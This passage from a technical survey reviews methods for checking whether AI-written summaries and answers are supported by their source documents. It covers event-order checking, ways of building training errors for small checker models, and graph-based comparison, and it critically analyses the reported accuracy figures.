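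GPT-5.2-chat's result suggests that reading the whole text is not enough to catch ordering errors reliably. GPT-5.2-chat is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better.

### DoveScore

Zheng and colleagues also propose a checker, DoveScore, that compares the order of events as well as the facts. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into descriptive facts, such as "the valve was made of steel", and events, such as "the valve burst".
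2. DoveScore checks each fact and event against the source separately, as FActScore does.
3. It checks whether the sequence of events in the text agrees with the sequence in the source.
4. It combines the results into a weighted precision score, so a text loses points for a false statement or for a wrong order.

Suppose a simplified version of the score gives equal weight to the share of events that the source supports and the share of event pairs in the right order. The source supports all four events in the valve summary, but only one of the six pairs is in the right order. The summary therefore scores (1 + 1/6)/2, or about 0.58, while the same four events in the right order would score 1.

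DoveScore reached an AUC of about 65 percent on MontageLie, more than 8 points above the other checkers that split the text. At that level, it still scores a false text above a true one in about a third of comparisons. It clearly beat AlignScore, but GPT-4o-mini did almost as well by reading the whole text once. DoveScore's main advantage over that simpler method is that it can show an editor which fact or part of the sequence is wrong.

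Some of the remaining errors probably come from mistakes in working out when events happened. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 360 narratives, asking how every pair of events was related in time, with 13 possible answers such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". Counting only answers in a usable format, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on 75 percent of pairs and GPT-6-Luna on 73 percent. Always answering "before" would have been right on 59 and 62 percent of those pairs, respectively.

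GPT-6-Luna's accuracy fell from 80 percent on passages with 8 to 15 events to 59 percent on those with more than 40. The models failed most on flashbacks, where the passage tells the later event first. DoveScore has a simpler task than choosing among 13 relations, but a novel or a television script can contain many flashbacks. If DoveScore gets the order of events in the source wrong, it will penalize a correct summary. The models also almost never recognized when events partly overlapped, and such events may have no single correct order to check.

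Another approach is to turn the order into claims. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) uses a splitting prompt that keeps a cause, time order or contrast as a separate fact if the summary asserts it. From "The manager resigned because the valve burst", the splitter would extract the two events and the causal link between them. This would catch a false "because" or "after", but it wouldn't help with the valve summary, which only implies its order.

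A splitter could also write out the implied order, for example as "The company postponed maintenance after the manager resigned." It would only need to compare each event with the next, because if every neighbouring pair is in the right order, so is the whole list. A text with 40 events would need 39 extra claims, instead of the 780 needed to compare every pair. But the two events in a claim may be far apart in the source, so checking the claim against one chunk at a time would often fail. The method would also raise some false alarms, because readers don't always take the order of sentences as the order of events.

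### Errors that models make unprompted

MontageLie's false accounts are deliberate, and a model summarizing a document would not normally be expected to shuffle it. Early studies of errors that models made without being told to found few errors of order. *FRSUM* (2022) grouped discourse link errors with two other types because all three were rare in generated summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues had people label 2,250 summaries from older systems. They found no discourse link errors in one collection because its summaries were only one sentence long. In the other, where summaries averaged three sentences, the better systems made fewer errors overall, but wrong links and unclear pronouns made up a larger share of them.

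Longer summaries give models more chances to confuse the order of events. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had five models summarize 26 recent novels and hired people who had already read each book to judge the summaries. In their general comments, the readers criticized the chronology of 33 percent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries, 36 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's, 46 percent of GPT-4's, 50 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and 62 percent of Mixtral's.

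These models are old, and a complaint about chronology doesn't necessarily mean the order misled anyone about causes. How the models read the books may also have contributed to the chronology problems. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo read at least 100,000 tokens at a time, while the others summarized pieces of about 2,000 tokens and then merged the summaries. Merging gives a model many chances to misplace events.

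Models therefore do put events in the wrong order without being prompted to, at least when summarizing long stories. These summaries probably misplace only one or two events. That is closer to MontageLie's extreme level, where none of the checkers in the table reaches 60 percent, than to its easy level, where the events are almost completely reversed. The more heavily shuffled accounts better represent deliberate deception, such as a misleading article made entirely from true statements.

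Models can also produce a false account by combining true facts about two people with the same name into one biography. Chiang and Lee found that four open models often did this when the retrieved passages described several people who shared a name, while ChatGPT did it much less.

### Causes, conditions and omissions

False causes also appear in unprompted summaries. Kim and colleagues classified 205 unfaithful claims and found that 11 percent were about cause and effect. In one claim, a woman's abusive former boyfriend became a murder suspect because the killings were meticulous. The reader who checked it said he became a suspect because he had abused her.

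The wording of the source can make a cause harder to recognize. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that some models did much worse when a text put the effect before the cause, especially without an explicit word such as "because". News articles often start with the outcome, so this could affect a checker even when the summary has the events in the right order.

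People also accept some loose causal language. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a checklist for a model that judges summaries of conversations. One item is whether the conversation supports the reasons, consequences and sequence of events in the summary. A revision relaxed this item to allow loose phrasing, because human annotators had accepted summaries that used it. A checker that rejected every causal link the source didn't state outright would be stricter than human readers.

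The checklist also covers whether the summary keeps conditions and exceptions. Suppose that, according to a report, the plant will reopen in June if the new valve passes inspection. A summary might read, "The company will inspect the new valve. The plant will reopen in June." The second sentence is unsupported, but a checker that overlooks the "if" in the report could accept it. The splitter in *Don't Scroll Back* is prompted to preserve conditions and comparisons, but it can only preserve those the summary still contains. There seem to be few separate measurements of how often checkers catch lost conditions or false comparisons between sentences.

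A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. For example, a summary might read, "The company postponed maintenance on a valve. The valve burst. The plant manager resigned." All three sentences are true and in the right order, but they omit that the company knew about the crack in the valve. DoveScore would give this summary a perfect score because it checks only the facts and events that the text includes.

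Current models often fail to recognize this kind of omission. *RCMN* (2026) tested whether models could identify how messages in public debate mislead people. On omission and selective presentation, Claude Fable 5 had an F1 score of 0.46 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.28, compared with 0.65 and 0.59 on exaggeration and distorted quantities. Those messages were not summaries of a given document, so the scores may not carry over directly to summaries. A summary also has to leave out most of its source, so a checker would need to judge which omissions change what a reader concludes.

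## Training small checkers on constructed errors

A small checker learns to recognize support from labelled examples. Entailment datasets, which people have already labelled, are poorly suited to this training because most of them pair short texts. A model trained on them rarely has to check several facts in one statement or combine several sentences to confirm a single fact. *MiniCheck* trained Flan-T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, on 21,000 difficult examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset. The resulting checker had a balanced accuracy of 59.9 percent on LLM-AggreFact. A checker trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples reached only 61.4 percent. Adding 14,000 examples designed for the task to the 21,000 raised the score to 74.7 percent.

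More than half of that gain came from scores that were better placed relative to the threshold. When the threshold was tuned separately for each dataset, the checker trained only on ANLI reached 69.1 percent and the one trained on the full data reached 75.1, so the gap shrank from 15 points to 6. Tuning requires labelled claims from the material being checked, which many users don't have.

Real errors that people have found and labelled would make better training data, but collecting them takes a lot of time. The three people who reviewed a sample of *MiniCheck*'s training data took about 100 seconds per example, with documents that averaged less than 200 words. That training data has about 7,500 unsupported claims. In ExpertQA, one of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact, only a fifth of the claims are unsupported, so finding 7,500 real errors in similar data would mean labelling about 37,000 claims.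 This would take more than 1,000 hours, even with only one person labelling each claim. Most existing collections of real errors are also used as tests, and a checker can't be fairly tested on data it was trained on.

Earlier researchers created training errors with little effort by swapping names or negating sentences in correct summaries. A checker trained on these errors learns to spot them, but newer language models make other kinds of mistakes.

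### MiniCheck's two recipes

Both of *MiniCheck*'s recipes mostly leave the claim alone and change the document. The first starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia and writes documents to fit them:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when a reader combines them.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions.
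4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each with one of the sentences missing.
5. The full claim, and every smaller claim made from some of its facts, then goes with each document as a labelled pair.

One claim in *MiniCheck* is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The claim contains two facts, the number of people and the stadium's capacity. The first combines separate statements in the document that the caravan had more than 5,000 people and that it camped at the stadium. The second combines the stadium's former capacity of 1,500 with a renovation that doubled its seating. *MiniCheck* shows the complete document and three incomplete ones, which give twelve labelled pairs.

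| Document | Whole claim | "Over 5,000 were staying there" | "It holds 3,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the renovation that doubled the seating | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the caravan and its size | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |
| Without the original 1,500 seats | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

Each column has both labels, so a model can't learn to label a claim by how plausible it sounds. Three of the four rows also have both labels, so it can't rely on the document alone and has to compare the claim with it.

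Leaving out a sentence doesn't always leave the claim unsupported, because the other sentences may imply the missing fact. GPT-4 checked whether the fact still followed from the remaining sentence of its pair and the claim's other facts, which is easier than judging a whole document. The claim still had support in 53 percent of cases, and *MiniCheck* discarded those documents.

The second recipe starts with about 300 real news articles of roughly 500 words each. GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each third of an article, which becomes the claim, and GPT-3.5 splits it into facts. A program then deletes the sentences of that third one at a time, and GPT-4 judges every fact against each shortened version. It also judges the facts against the other two thirds of the article, which may happen to contain the same information. If Ent(D, a) is 1 when GPT-4 finds that document D supports fact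 a, and 0 otherwise, the label of a claim with k facts is

label(D, c) = the lowest of Ent(D, a₁), …, Ent(D, aₖ)

One claim is that delayed films could cost cinemas $500 million in 2024. The source passage gives only the two parts of that total, perhaps $400 million for one group of films and $100 million or more for another, so a checker has to add them.

The documents in this recipe are more realistic, but the labels depend entirely on GPT-4's judgement. The recipe also takes many calls, since the deletions alone need 24 verdicts for an eight-sentence passage and a claim with three facts.

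*MiniCheck* had three people label 40 examples from each recipe and settle their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels 80 percent of the time for the first recipe and 78 percent for the second. Individual annotators matched the agreed labels 85 and 88 percent of the time. Roughly one training label in five may therefore be wrong, though the samples are small. Many of the disputed cases were borderline. In one, the claim was that a couple married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the document only mentioned them living there after the wedding.

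The constructed examples improved accuracy despite the noise. Removing only the first recipe's examples lowered Flan-T5's balanced accuracy from 74.7 to 72.7 percent, and removing only the second's lowered it to 71.5 percent. The 14,000 examples also raised the balanced accuracy of AlignScore's model from 70.4 to 72.7 percent, although it had already trained on 4.7 million examples of other kinds.

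*MiniCheck* also tried simpler recipes, which did worse. In one, GPT-4 wrote a supporting document and then edited it so that it no longer supported the claim, without first building pairs of sentences. In another, GPT-4 inserted errors directly into correct summaries. A checker trained on those summaries scored below chance on held-out examples from the original recipe, so it had not learned to combine sentences.

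### FactCG's chains of relations

Lei and colleagues built FactCG's training data to address two weaknesses in this approach. First, the earlier hop counts indicate that *MiniCheck*'s training claims combine fewer facts than real model-written claims do. Second, a checker trained on GPT-4's verdicts also learns GPT-4's mistakes.

Their recipe uses the same news documents as *MiniCheck*. GPT-4o first turns a document into a graph of triples. A program picks a chain of three or four connected relations, and GPT-4o writes a short claim that mentions everything in the chain. The document and the claim form a supported example. GPT-4o then removes one of the chain's relations from the document, changing as little else as possible. The shortened document and the same claim form an unsupported example. If r is the deleted relation, the two examples are

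(D, c) → supported

(D without r, c) → unsupported

The instructions for the deletion step include a passage saying that the moth *Indogrammodes pectinicornalis* is found in India, and that India is the seventh-largest country by area and the second most populous. A claim built from it could be "This moth lives in the world's seventh-largest country." Deleting the relation between India and its area removes only the words about size, so the passage still mentions the moth, India and India's population. A checker that accepts claims because their names appear in the passage will wrongly accept this one.

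The claim depends on the relation that was removed from the document, so its label is "unsupported", and no model has to judge whether the shortened document supports it. This works even when the claim is too hard for GPT-4o to check, so a small checker could in principle become better at checking than the model that wrote its training data.

However, models still carry out these steps, and their mistakes can make the label wrong. The deletion fails if the document states the fact twice, for example if a later sentence mentions that only six countries are larger than India. It also fails if the rewritten passage drops "by area" but keeps "seventh-largest country". The claim may not need the deleted relation, because the recipe requires it to mention every *thing* in the chain but not to state every relation. If GPT-4o misreads the document when it writes the claim, the "supported" label is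 also wrong.

*MiniCheck*'s deletions worked differently, so its 53 percent rate doesn't apply here, but it suggests that deleting text without checking the result is unsafe. Lei and colleagues do not report how often their deletions failed.

The chains supplied only 2,068 examples. Another 14,646 came from HotpotQA and Musique, two collections of multihop questions. GPT-4o rewrote each question and its answer as a statement. Some of the unsupported examples came from deleting a relation, and others from questions that the documents could not answer. Lei and colleagues added all these examples to *MiniCheck*'s data.

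### Results with the same base models

The fairest comparison keeps the base model the same and changes the training data. This table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent, that Lei and colleagues reported on all eleven datasets of LLM-AggreFact. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are language models about half the size of Flan-T5.

| Base model | MiniCheck, tuned thresholds | FactCG, tuned thresholds | MiniCheck, threshold 0.5 | FactCG, threshold 0.5 |
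|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

FactCG is ahead on all three base models when thresholds are tuned for each dataset, but only on DeBERTa when the threshold is 0.5. Its best model beats GPT-4o, which scored 75.9 percent, by 1.3 points with tuned thresholds and trails it by 0.3 points without them. Lei and colleagues trained each model once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

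They also removed parts of the new data to see how much each contributed. The figures are changes in balanced accuracy with tuned thresholds, measured in points.

| Data removed | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains from news documents | −0.7 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Statements from question datasets | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Both | −1.9 | −3.1 | −1.3 |

The DeBERTa column is odd because removing either part barely lowers the score, but removing both lowers it by 3.1 points. On every dataset, the loss from removing both equals the gap between FactCG and MiniCheck with the same base model, so the row with both removed probably repeats the main comparison. Some of the 3.1 points may come from differences other than the data, since FactCG's DeBERTa version puts the document and claim into a written question with yes-or-no options and reads chunks of 550 tokens, while MiniCheck reads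 about 400. The other two columns suggest that the new data adds between one and two points.

Training on claims built from branching sets of relations gave scores 0.1 to 0.7 points lower than training on claims built from simple chains. Lei and colleagues suggest that branching claims are easier because they break down into several shorter ones.

### Checkers that explain their verdicts

MiniCheck and FactCG return a score without explaining it. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained checkers that go through a text sentence by sentence, quote the relevant evidence, name the type of error, explain it and write a correction. Constructed errors are well suited to this kind of training because whoever plants an error already knows its type and correction.

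Their recipe changes the claim but not the document. Several language models write summaries, and a model links each summary sentence to the source sentences that support it. A model then inserts an error of a chosen type, explaining the change as it makes it. The six types are a wrong action, a wrong person or thing, a wrong circumstance, a confused reference, a wrong link between events, and an addition from outside the document. Some of the nine ways of inserting these errors are subtle. For example, one presents a company's forecast of growth as growth that has already happened, and another shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Each summary yields nine faulty versions and one correct one, for a total of 15,660 training examples. In a sample of 100, human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the inserted errors.

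Bai and colleagues tested the trained checkers on 519 examples made by the same recipe and corrected by hand. For each example, a checker chooses one of the six error types or "no error", and its score is balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over these seven classes. The checker based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.3 percent. The best general model, GPT-4o with one worked example, scored 64.7 percent, and GPT-5 scored 49.1 percent. On wrong links between events, the error type closest to the false orders of the previous section, the trained checker was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.

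Most of this lead disappears on real errors. FRANK, from Pagnoni and colleagues, is a collection of human-labelled summaries with the same error types. On it, the Qwen version scored 77.2 percent, DeepSeek-V3.2 77.1 and GPT-5 76.5. The checker had evidently learned the particular errors the recipe plants, including their style. When Bai and colleagues used a different model to plant the errors in a second test set, the Qwen version's score fell from 92.3 to 81.5 percent, still far ahead of the general models.

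Learning to explain errors seemed to make the model a better yes-or-no checker. On six datasets with two labels, Qwen3-8B's average F1 rose from 72.5 to 83.7 percent, compared with 81.4 for MiniCheck, 80.3 for FactCG and 85.9 for GPT-5. But the version based on Llama 3.1 reached only 77.5 percent, so this training doesn't guarantee an improvement over simpler checkers. Writing everything out is also slow, at 34 to 38 seconds per text.

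Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to reason before giving a verdict and then justify it. They started with 86,024 web documents and had Llama 3.3 rewrite them in 18 styles, such as reports and dialogues. Llama then wrote one claim for each document, following an instruction to make the claim supported by the document, contradicted by it or absent from it, and that instruction became the claim's label.

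The training data for the reasoning came from a large model (Qwen3-32B) and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B), which both judged every claim. The large model's answer counted as the better one. Examples were dropped if the large model's verdict disagreed with the label, or if either of two other models preferred the tiny model's answer. This left 75,360 pairs of answers. Training on these pairs makes the checker more likely to produce the better answer and less likely to produce the worse one.

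HalluGuard scored 75.7 percent on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 73.8 for Qwen3-4B before training and 77.6 for Qwen3-32B. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the eleven datasets, where accuracy rose by 11 and 9 points. Accuracy fell on five of the other nine, by up to 4 points.

HalluGuard's score fell to 67.6 percent when Bergeron and colleagues switched off its reasoning, and to 48.1 percent when they trained it only on the better answers, without the worse ones for contrast. The second score is worse than guessing, and any answer outside the required structure counted as wrong, so the model probably had trouble with the format. The size of that drop is therefore a poor measure of how well the model judged claims.

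On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims and accepted 13,649 of 15,045 supported ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, but 1,396 of the 2,380 claims it flagged were actually supported.

### Training for the same verdict on a paraphrase

A checker should give the same verdict when someone rewords a claim without changing its meaning. Two studies by an overlapping group of researchers use reworded examples as extra training material, which needs no new labels. In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) made paraphrases by translating documents and claims into French and back. Besides getting the original example right, the checker must give the paraphrase a probability close to the original's and label it correctly. Each of these two requirements has a weight that grows for as long as the checker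 violates it.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Efficient Document-Grounded Factuality Detection via Cross-Paraphrastic Invariance Learning*, went further and used only 2 or 3 percent of FactCG's labelled data, or about 330 to 500 examples. In a first stage, DeBERTa learns to turn each document and claim into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how similar two examples are. Let s⁺ be the similarity between two paraphrases of one example, and s⁻ the similarity between a supported and an unsupported claim about the same document. Training reduces the penalty

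max(0, s⁻ − s⁺ + 1.5)

Because both claims in the second pair are about the same document, the model can't tell them apart by topic. The training favours pairs that the model still rates as similar, but leaves out the most similar ones, which may be mislabelled. In the second stage, the model trains as an ordinary checker on the same few hundred examples.

The reported F1 scores on LLM-AggreFact are 77.1 percent for FactCG, 79.7 for Lin and colleagues' checker, and 81.0 and 81.6 for the versions with 2 and 3 percent of the labels. These scores aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies above, and they are a weak basis for ranking checkers. The F1 here measures how well a checker identifies *supported* claims, which are the majority in most of the datasets. If a share p of the claims is supported, a checker that accepts every claim has

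F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where p is 0.9, accepting everything would score 94.7 percent. Chen and colleagues' better version scored 94.8 percent. Across all eleven datasets, accepting everything would average about 73 percent, more than the 67 percent they list for the untrained version of SummaC.

The thresholds also seem to differ between checkers. Chen and colleagues say they chose every checker's threshold to maximize F1. On the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, this should bring any checker close to 94.7 percent, but FactCG scores 78.4. The older checkers' figures match those in the earlier study, where Lin and colleagues set each checker's threshold by that checker's own procedure. Nearly all of Lin and colleagues' gain over FactCG comes from three datasets in which at least four-fifths of the claims are supported, so the gain may reflect a more lenient threshold.

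The comparisons within Chen and colleagues' study are more informative, if they chose those thresholds the same way each time. With 2 percent of the labels, dropping the first stage lowered F1 from 81.0 to 76.8 percent. Adding the paraphrases as more training examples gave 77.3 percent. However, the earlier study lists the same eleven scores under the name of an older checker, FactCC, so it is unclear what they measure. Using only one language for the paraphrases gave between 73 and 78 percent.

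Translation can also change what a claim means. If translation turns "may prevent strokes" into "prevents strokes", the training data will contain a false claim labeled "supported". Chen and colleagues kept every translation without checking it, and they list this as a limitation.

### Combining chunks before the verdict

All the small checkers that read a document in chunks keep only the highest chunk score, so they can't combine evidence from two chunks, however good their training data is. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) changes the model to remove this limit. An encoder, a model that turns text into numbers, processes each chunk of the document and of the summary separately. An extra layer then compares and combines the numbers from all the chunks, and the checker gives a single verdict on the whole summary. A book chapter of 5,000 tokens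 becomes about ten chunks of 512 tokens, so the extra layer has little to compute.

The training data consisted of expert-written summaries of book chapters. GPT-4o introduced errors into about half of them, either by adding an invented sentence or by rewriting one to contradict the original. Each label again follows from whether GPT-4o altered the summary, provided the experts' summaries were correct. Nobody reviewed the altered summaries by hand.

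Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 67.2 percent for the encoder, compared with 57.4 for GPT-4o-mini reading the whole chapter and 54.0 for a system that has GPT-4o-mini extract and check claims one by one. The encoder also processed about 19 summaries a second, while GPT-4o-mini took more than a second for each. But the encoder's accuracy figure is doubtful because it doesn't match the precision and recall reported in the same study. Balanced accuracy calculated from those values is about 58 percent for the encoder, while the same calculation matches the reported figures for both GPT-4o-mini methods. The encoder's lead over GPT-4o-mini reading the whole chapter may therefore be about one point rather than ten.

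The test also doesn't show whether the encoder can connect distant facts, because each planted error sits in a single sentence and a checker could catch many of them without connecting facts at all. A harder test would use claims whose evidence is split between two chunks, like the one about the maker of Tarvex.

*Fast and Faithful* (2026) lengthens the input that an encoder can read at once, so the document doesn't have to be split into chunks. The encoder marks the individual words of an answer that the document doesn't support. These encoders represent a token's position by rotating the token's numbers through an angle, and they become unreliable at positions beyond those seen in training. Slowing the rotation keeps the angles for a longer document within the range used in training. The encoder then needs more training on long documents, but the usual training task, filling in missing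 words, can weaken its ability to use distant passages, so the method includes steps to preserve that ability.

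## Comparing a graph of the claim with a graph of the source

Another way to bring distant facts together is to turn both texts into knowledge graphs before comparing them. In the invented report about Tarvex, two facts that are forty pages apart then share a node:

Ravel → bought in 2019 → Oldine → makes → Tarvex

A graph can also keep the link that splitting a claim into atomic facts loses. In a graph of "The maker of Tarvex was bought by Ravel in 2019", a single node represents the unnamed company that both makes Tarvex and was bought by Ravel. If Ravel instead bought Dunmore Paints, which doesn't make Tarvex, no node in the source's graph has both relations.

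Lei and colleagues used such graphs to write training data. The methods below use them during the check, though some build a graph without using its links.

### Checking triples one at a time

Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *GraphEval*, turn only the generated text into a graph. One call to a language model lists the triples. An entailment model then compares each triple with the whole source, and GraphEval flags the text if any triple has a probability above 0.5 of being unsupported. (An unrelated method of the same name, from *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024), tests what a model knows without a source document.)

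GraphEval judges each triple alone, so a triple is an atomic fact in a stricter format. The number of calls to the entailment model grows as it does with atomic facts, and GraphEval misses the Tarvex error for the same reason.

GraphEval raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 points across three entailment models and three sets of news summaries. When the sets are weighted by size, the weakest model gained 9.8 points and the strongest 3.7, so splitting again helped a weak checker most. GraphEval made almost no difference on summaries averaging 18 words.

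Information can be awkward to express as triples. GraphEval's extraction instructions require the model to keep related information together, because splitting it could change the meaning. In one example, "had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than" is a single relation between Italy and China. The model must also discard any triple that doesn't read as a sentence. If it discards a triple instead of rewording it, GraphEval never checks that piece of the text.

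A failed triple shows where to make a correction. Sansford and colleagues had a model correct each failed triple against the source, then insert the correction into the text in a second call. In the largest set, GraphEval itself classified 55 to 60 percent of the faulty summaries as fixed, compared with 49 to 53 percent after a plain instruction to correct the summary, but nobody checked the corrections by hand.

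### Matching the two graphs directly

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, build a graph of the source as well and look for each part of the answer's graph in it. They designed the method for legal documents, and it uses two measures:

entity grounding = things in the answer that also appear in the source / all things in the answer

relation preservation = relations in the answer that match one in the source / all relations in the answer

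Entities and relations from the user's question also count as matches. The final score is a weighted average that gives entity grounding a weight of about 0.7.

That weighting can give a high score to text with swapped details. For example, the false sentence about the blood-pressure trial gives the 40 mg group the 3 percent rate of dizziness and the 10 mg group the 11 percent rate. Both groups and both numbers are in the report, so entity grounding is 1. Neither relation matches, so relation preservation is 0 and the score is 0.7. If the answer also contains four correct relations, the score rises to 0.9.

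On questions about leases and court opinions, entity grounding alone had an AUC of 87 percent, relation preservation alone 65 percent, and the two together 89 percent. The relations added little, partly because Noël and colleagues made many of the false answers by replacing a name with one that wasn't in the document. A search for names can catch those without a graph.

Matching also requires enough text. On TruthfulQA, a set of short general questions, more than 70 percent of the graphs were empty or nearly empty, and the AUC was 42 percent, worse than guessing. On contracts with convoluted clauses, the AUC fell from 94 to 85 percent because the extractor missed some names.

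Noël and colleagues describe an answer as provably grounded if its whole graph fits inside the source's graph. The proof applies only to the graphs, so the text may still be wrong. If the source says "may prevent strokes", the answer says "prevents strokes", and the extractor drops the "may", the graphs can match perfectly. Strict matching can also reject a correct claim, since a node labelled "the maker of Tarvex" doesn't match one labelled "Oldine", even if Oldine makes Tarvex.

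### How GraphCheck works

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GraphCheck*, give a language model both texts and a numerical summary of each graph. They wanted to catch multihop errors in long documents without a separate call for every fact. The method has five steps:

1. A language model extracts triples from the claim and from the source document.
2. A text encoder turns the name of each thing and each relation into a list of numbers, called a vector.
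3. A graph neural network passes information between neighbouring things and updates their vectors.
4. The network adds up the vectors in each graph, which leaves one vector for the claim and one for the source.
5. A further layer, the projector, converts these two vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The model reads them together with the full texts and answers "support" or "unsupport".

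The third step is called message passing. If vᵢ is the vector of thing i, and eⱼᵢ the vector of the relation from thing j to thing i, one round computes

new vᵢ = UPDATE(vᵢ, sum over neighbours j of MESSAGE(vⱼ, eⱼᵢ))

MESSAGE and UPDATE are small neural networks. The fourth and fifth steps are

h = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

verdict = LLM(P(h of the claim), P(h of the source), both texts)

where P is the projector. Chen and colleagues trained the graph network on MiniCheck's 14,000 constructed examples, with three-fifths for training and the rest for validation and testing. They left the language model itself unchanged.

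The two Tarvex triples can illustrate message passing, with simple addition in place of the neural networks. A message is then the neighbour's vector plus the relation's vector, and an update adds the messages to the node's old vector. R, O and T are the starting vectors of Ravel, Oldine and Tarvex, b is the vector for "bought in 2019", and m is the vector for "makes".

| Thing | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
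|---|---|---|---|
| Ravel | R | R | R |
| Oldine | O | O + R + b | O + 2R + 2b |
| Tarvex | T | T + O + m | T + 2O + R + b + 2m |

After one round, Tarvex's vector includes its maker. After two, it also includes the maker's buyer, Ravel, although no sentence in the report mentions both Tarvex and Ravel. Pairwise checking discards this indirect connection. If Ravel had bought Dunmore instead, Tarvex's vector would end as T + 2O + 2m, which doesn't include Ravel.

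The next step adds the vectors, which makes the missing link harder to detect. When Ravel bought Oldine, the sum is T + 3O + 4R + 3b + 2m. When Ravel bought Dunmore, whose vector is D, the sum is T + 3O + D + 3R + 2b + 2m. The sums differ, but the model has to infer the missing link from small differences in how much of each vector they contain. The trained networks can preserve more than plain addition does, but even a source with fifty triples ends up as a single vector, and GraphCheck never compares one triple with another.

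The wording of a triple can also affect where information travels. If the extractor writes (Oldine, bought in 2019 by, Ravel), both arrows point away from Oldine. Messages in the formula follow the arrows, so Tarvex would never receive anything from Ravel. The number of rounds limits how far information travels. GraphCheck uses two to four rounds, and two are too few for information to cross a chain of four relations.

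### GraphCheck's results

Chen and colleagues tested GraphCheck on seven datasets, four general and three medical. The table gives average balanced accuracy in percent.

| Checker | General (4 sets) | Medical (3 sets) | All 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 56.4 | 77.2 | 65.3 |
| GraphCheck with Llama | 65.7 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B alone | 53.3 | 77.4 | 63.6 |
| GraphCheck with Qwen | 66.7 | 75.9 | 70.7 |
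| MiniCheck | 66.7 | 70.1 | 68.1 |
| GraphEval | 65.7 | 64.3 | 65.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 78.3 | 73.6 |

GraphCheck beats MiniCheck by 3 points overall, but the lead comes entirely from the medical sets, where the graphs contribute little. Llama without graphs already beats MiniCheck by 7.1 points on medical claims, and adding graphs extends the lead to 8.1. Adding graphs to Qwen lowers its medical average by 1.5 points. MiniCheck matches or slightly beats GraphCheck on the general sets, which include the longest documents, with a model about a hundredth of the size.

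The medical sets are also a poor test of multihop checking. Their claims average 12 to 14 words, and SciFact's are atomic by design. PubHealth's labels record whether journalists judged a claim to be true, so a large model may do well because of medical knowledge from its training.

GraphCheck helped most clearly on the general sets, where it raised Llama's average by 9.3 points and Qwen's by 13.4. But these gains may not come from the graphs. Llama by itself had no training for this task, while GraphCheck put trained components in front of the same model. Such components can act as a learned instruction that changes how readily the model answers "support", whatever the graph contains. More than half of what Flan-T5 gained from MiniCheck's examples came from better-placed scores, so a similar shift is plausible here. The plain models also received a differently worded prompt.

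Chen and colleagues don't report a fair control, which would train the same components on empty or scrambled graphs. When they compared two kinds of graph network on one set of news summaries, a graph attention network raised Llama's balanced accuracy by 12.8 points and a graph transformer raised it by only 4.7, so much of the gain depends on which network they trained.

GraphCheck's main results use whichever network did better on each general set, which gives an overall average of 71.1 percent. The average would be 70.4 percent with the graph attention network on all four general sets, and 69.7 percent with the graph transformer on all four.

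There is also little evidence about long documents. Average source length in the seven datasets ranges from 72 to 500 words, and the published settings limit text to 1,024 tokens. Chen and colleagues give no results by number of hops in the paper or its appendices, so these tests don't establish whether GraphCheck follows chains of facts better than other checkers do.

GraphCheck did worst relative to other checkers on the two sets with the longest claims, which average 55 and 63 words. Chen and colleagues suggest that extraction loses details from long claims. That can't be the whole explanation, because GraphEval also extracts triples from these claims and scored 7.1 and 2.4 points higher on the two sets.

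They also adapted GraphRAG, a general system that searches a knowledge graph and passes the results to a model, in this case GPT-4o. It averaged 70.6 percent, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o alone, and checking one dataset this way cost $47.90. However, they stored the claim's triples together with the source's, so a search could return the claim as evidence for itself.

### The cost of a single call

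Chen and colleagues count one model call per claim for GraphCheck, five for MiniCheck and nine for GraphEval. Their count for GraphCheck covers only the final verdict. Extracting the triples takes at least two more calls, one for the claim and one for the source.

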